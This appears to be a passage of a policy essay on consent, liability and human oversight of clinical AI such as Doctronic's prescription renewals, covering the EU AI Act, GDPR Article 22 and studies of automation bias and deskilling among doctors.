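Before the software discusses a renewal, the patient has to acknowledge four disclosures: who Doctronic is, that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. Doctronic's proposal adds that patients will consent to take part. These disclosures are better than what most patients hear about a sepsis score, but they deal mainly with privacy and identity. A patient deciding whether to trust the software with her heart medicine also needs to know:

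- whether a physician will check the renewal before she gets the drug
- that the software may not have seen her medical record
- how often reviewing physicians have questioned its recommendations
- which symptoms mean that she should see a doctor instead
- how to reach a physician, and what that costs
- who will compensate her if the software is wrong

All of this would fit on one screen. The first item has to change as the pilot moves between stages, because a patient who agreed when physicians were checking every renewal has not agreed to renewals without that check.

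The patient's choice also has to be voluntary. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and, according to its proposal, $39 for a video visit with a physician. According to the state's memo, an estimated 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. For someone about to run out of tablets, the realistic alternative to the software may be going without medication.

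A patient can validly consent to a treatment even if it is the only effective one. But when the only alternative to an AI renewal is no renewal, her agreement shows only that she prefers the AI renewal to going without. It doesn't excuse the company or the state from making the service as safe as they reasonably can. The state could give patients a better choice by extending the free telehealth appointment in its memo to anyone who would rather not use the software.

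### Consent that depends on the software's authority

Shaw and colleagues would require specific consent for both systems, because the software replaces a clinician's decision. They would require it even if the doctor could fully explain how the software reached its answer. They also want explicit consent when a chatbot takes a medical history, so that the patient knows she isn't talking to a doctor. Doctronic's software takes the patient's history and also replaces the clinician's decision.

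Doctronic's renewal software interprets a patient's answers about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, and combines them into a judgment. This is much closer to clinical reasoning than to the simple rule-following that Shaw and colleagues exempt, even though renewals may seem routine and Doctronic describes them as "guideline-based".

Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, proposes sorting medical AI into four levels, mainly by how much authority it has to make decisions. The level would determine what doctors must tell patients and who is liable for harm. The software could not be a legal person, so liability would always fall on people or organisations. Zhang worries that without such a scheme, doctors will either overload patients with warnings to protect themselves or say nothing about the AI.

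The proposal builds on a distinction already in Chinese law. Doctors must generally explain a patient's condition and treatment, but they need explicit consent for surgery and for "special" examinations and treatments, which include risky and experimental ones. A hospital can also be liable for failing to inform a patient even when the treatment was competent. In one case, a patient's eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a growth. The court found no fault with the operation, but held that the hospital had wronged the patient by not disclosing that risk, which denied the patient the chance to refuse.

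Linking disclosure and liability to authority is a good idea, because a company that takes over a doctor's decision should also take over the doctor's responsibility for it. But authority is a poor measure of danger, since software that renews vitamin E without a physician has more authority than a sepsis score and can do much less harm. A workable scheme would also need to consider how bad a mistake could be.

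It would also have to look at what clinicians actually do. A company could put a physician's name on every renewal and claim that its software only advises, even if the physician never reads the cases. European rules on solely automated decisions face the same problem.

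## European law on human oversight, and how well people oversee AI

Under European Union law, a doctor's signature does not necessarily turn a decision made by software into a human one. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes on its own. Both laws depend on a competent person being able to notice when software is wrong. Experiments with doctors suggest that they can do this only some of the time.

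### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a sepsis score, the provider would be the software company and the deployer would be the hospital. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
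- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

The list covers knowledge and authority but not time. A hospital could give a nurse training and an override button, then assign her so many patients that she has no time to use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* partly addresses this by requiring the hospital, as the deployer, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need, which could reasonably include enough staff.

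The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health or safety, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A hospital would struggle to justify continuing to use a sepsis score that it found was missing two-thirds of cases, as the first version of Epic's score did at Michigan.

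When software identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, Article 14 generally forbids the deployer to act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act does not require this confirmation for a diagnosis made by software.

### Most patients get no notice under the Act

Clinical AI can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act covers products that other European safety laws already regulate, including medical devices that an outside body has to assess before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The oversight duties apply to both groups, but the duty to tell people that a system makes or helps make decisions about them applies only to deployers of Annex III systems.

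The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* has the same limit. A person can ask the deployer what part the AI played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were, but only if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

| System | Human oversight | Notice | Explanation | Duties start |
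|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that an outside body must assess | Yes | No | No | August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request | December 2027 |
| Robotaxi | Left to vehicle law | No | No | Not applicable |

A European hospital will therefore have to tell emergency patients about software that helps decide how soon a doctor sees them, but the Act won't require it to tell ward patients about software that scores their risk of sepsis.

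The Act's notice requirements can have odd results. In an example from the European Commission, software that a public authority uses to invite people to screening, such as mammograms, is an Annex III system if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. The authority would have to tell women about that software, but the Act requires no notice about software that reads the mammogram, although a missed tumour is at least as serious as a missed invitation. Combining software might widen the duty, because Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, one module with an Annex III use can make the whole system high-risk.

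Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, writes that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. That claim is too broad, given the Annex III limit, but Ankolekar's practical concern is sound. Software may give a radiologist an 87 per cent probability that a nodule is malignant and highlight part of the scan, and she still can't tell her patient why. Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation would cover the system's recommendation, its confidence level, its known weaknesses and the alternatives.

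### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

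The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendments don't appear to postpone it. But the rules that define a high-risk system start later, and the Act exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. It's hard to see who could use the right before December 2027.

The exemption could last a long time, because a company may keep selling new copies of an old model as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, which should cover many public hospitals, but a private hospital could apparently keep using an unchanged model indefinitely. This is a realistic worry, since Epic's first sepsis score stayed in use for years after the Michigan study.

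The amendments kept medical devices under the Act, in Section A of Annex I, but moved machinery to Section B, where very little of the Act applies directly. However, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which requirements it will relax where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. It may limit the requirements in Article 14, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) notes that the Commission has proposed revising medical device law so that it becomes the primary framework. If that revision put medical devices in Section B, hospitals would lose their Article 26 duties too.

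### Vehicles and the people around them

Section B, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lists the laws under which the EU approves motor vehicles. Articles 14, 26 and 86 don't apply directly to these products. Instead, *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those requirements include Article 14, so future rules might require that a remote assistant be able to interpret a car's question correctly, which would have been relevant in Austin. The design requirements don't include notice or explanation.

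A pedestrian in Europe therefore has no right under the Act to learn that the car approaching her is driving itself, or to an explanation if it hits her. She has to rely on vehicle-approval law, national traffic law and the courts. The lack of an explanation matters more than the lack of notice, because she could do little with notice, but after a collision she would want to know what the car had detected and why it didn't brake. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that the right to an explanation doesn't cover even the AI safety components that manage road traffic, which are in Annex III.

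The amendments did add a rule that lets a member state allow companies to test high-risk AI in vehicles under real-world conditions, provided it first adopts a framework that includes most of the Act's existing safeguards for such tests. These include qualified oversight and the informed consent of the test's subjects. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates in testing in real-world conditions". A passenger meets this definition, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car probably doesn't, in which case her consent isn't required. It is similarly uncertain whether Elaine Herzberg was a "human subject" under American research rules.

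### Decisions based solely on software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

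The rules are stricter for health data. Software may use health data to make such a decision alone only if the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A European version of Doctronic's prescription service would probably need each patient's explicit consent to work without a physician.

Article 22 is little use to a pedestrian even if it covers her. A person refused a loan can ask a human to review the decision, but a review cannot undo a collision.

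In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. Under that reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to her, and the lender would owe her an explanation it couldn't give.

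The judgment concerned credit, and how far it extends to medicine is uncertain. If it does apply there, Article 22 is, oddly, more likely to cover a score that staff trust than one they ignore. A sepsis score would be covered if nurses checked only the patients it flagged. At Michigan, however, clinicians treated many patients with sepsis whom the score had missed, so the hospital was hardly drawing strongly on it.

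Ankolekar notes that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a clinician formally makes the decision. Paradoxically, oversight meant to protect patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem by covering decisions that people make using AI, but only for Annex III systems. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect compared with the GDPR's equivalent right.

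### When a signature is a formality

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR before the regulation took effect. Under these guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply whatever the software produces.

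Human review can be a formality, as in one extreme American example. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals to pay claims that software had flagged over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine care. But no doctor can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so these signatures couldn't have added any medical judgment.

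Most cases are less obvious. A clinician's involvement seems real if she has information that the software lacks, enough time to consider it, and no penalty for disagreeing. A radiologist who examines a scan before seeing the software's output meets the first condition, but a physician who prescribes an anticoagulant because of a prediction she can't check does not.

How often clinicians disagree with the software also helps show whether they are checking its recommendations. If a hospital's doctors accept 10,000 recommendations in a row, either the software is nearly perfect or they have stopped checking. But some disagreement doesn't show that oversight works, because the doctors may be rejecting correct recommendations and accepting wrong ones.

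### Doctors who get wrong advice

Under Article 14, overseers are expected to interpret output correctly, using whatever explanations are available. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how much explanations help. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it also highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced it.

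The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily have been chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be biased in this way. They took part in 2022 and early 2023, so doctors with more training might do better.

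Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors who had that training. Their preprint reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice as well as ordinary medical sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases, while the others got unaltered advice.

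| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases without errors. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, it got the leading diagnosis right in about 62 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong.

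The trial was small and used written cases. Half of the second group's advice was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If errors were rarer, doctors might be less alert to them, like the safety operator in Tempe. Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But training and awareness were not enough, and similar experiments with mammogram readers found the same weakness.

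Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This fits the evidence. A provider can use its manual to warn users about the bias, but the warning won't help much if the software shows its answer before the doctor has formed her own, or if she has two minutes for each patient.

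Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone did better than the AI alone. So as medical software improves, a doctor's corrections may add less accuracy, and her mistaken corrections may do more harm.

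### Losing the skill to disagree

Overseers also need to be able to do the task without the software, and relying on it may erode that ability. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that had begun using AI in colonoscopy. The software marks possible polyps on the video during the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

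The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The difference remained after they adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex.

This was not a randomised trial, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the kind of patients they saw without AI. In the same later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Yet a 2023 meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials, led by Cesare Hassan, found that such software raised detection from 36 to 44 per cent. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it within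 three months, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation seems at least as likely, so the study doesn't prove that doctors lose skill, but it is a reason to measure whether they do.

Article 14 gives an overseer the power to decide not to use a system, but this protects patients only if she can still do the work unaided. A hospital could measure that ability without much difficulty by having doctors do some procedures without the software each month and tracking their results.

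### Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also found that because the policies make oversight look like a safeguard, they legitimise flawed or controversial software that governments might otherwise have to fix or abandon. They also shift responsibility from the officials who chose the software to the employees who use it.

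IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. In *Outgrowing the infancy?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) fear "MHC-washing" in health care, where companies adopt the label "meaningful human control" without changing anything.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

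A hospital could apply the first part to clinical software by mixing 100 wrong recommendations into a set of past cases, asking its doctors to review the cases under normal time pressure, and counting how many of the errors they catch. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

The hospital should also count how often doctors overrule correct recommendations. Suppose the software is right in 95 of every 100 cases. If a doctor corrects three of its five errors but wrongly overrules three of its correct answers, there are still five mistakes. A hospital that counted only the errors she caught would think its oversight was working well.

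Green wrote his proposal for governments. Requiring public approval for every tool in every clinic would be slow, and the delay could harm patients if the software is better than current practice. A reasonable compromise would be to require the evidence for any tool that could cause serious harm, and to leave public review to the national or regional bodies that approve medical devices.

### What overseers are still good for

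There is some evidence that human oversight of AI works, although *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims there is none. If the rough estimate from Qazi's trial is right, physicians still reached the correct diagnosis in about three out of five cases with bad advice. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists often overruled the software, and false alarms did not rise. An overseer who catches 60 per cent of errors is valuable, as long as the system's designers don't assume she catches them all.

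Overseers can also notice things that no accuracy test covers. A nurse may see that a patient with a low risk score looks grey and confused, or realise that the software is using another patient's record.

The other defence is that oversight keeps someone answerable. A patient can ask a doctor why she acted on a recommendation, and a medical board can discipline her if she acted carelessly. If she were removed because she misses errors, the patient would have to seek answers from the company's lawyers. But a doctor can be required to explain a decision without taking the blame for it. If a hospital's own tests show that its doctors miss 40 per cent of the software's errors, it would be unfair to blame one of them for a typical miss, and the managers who relied on her to catch it should answer for it instead.
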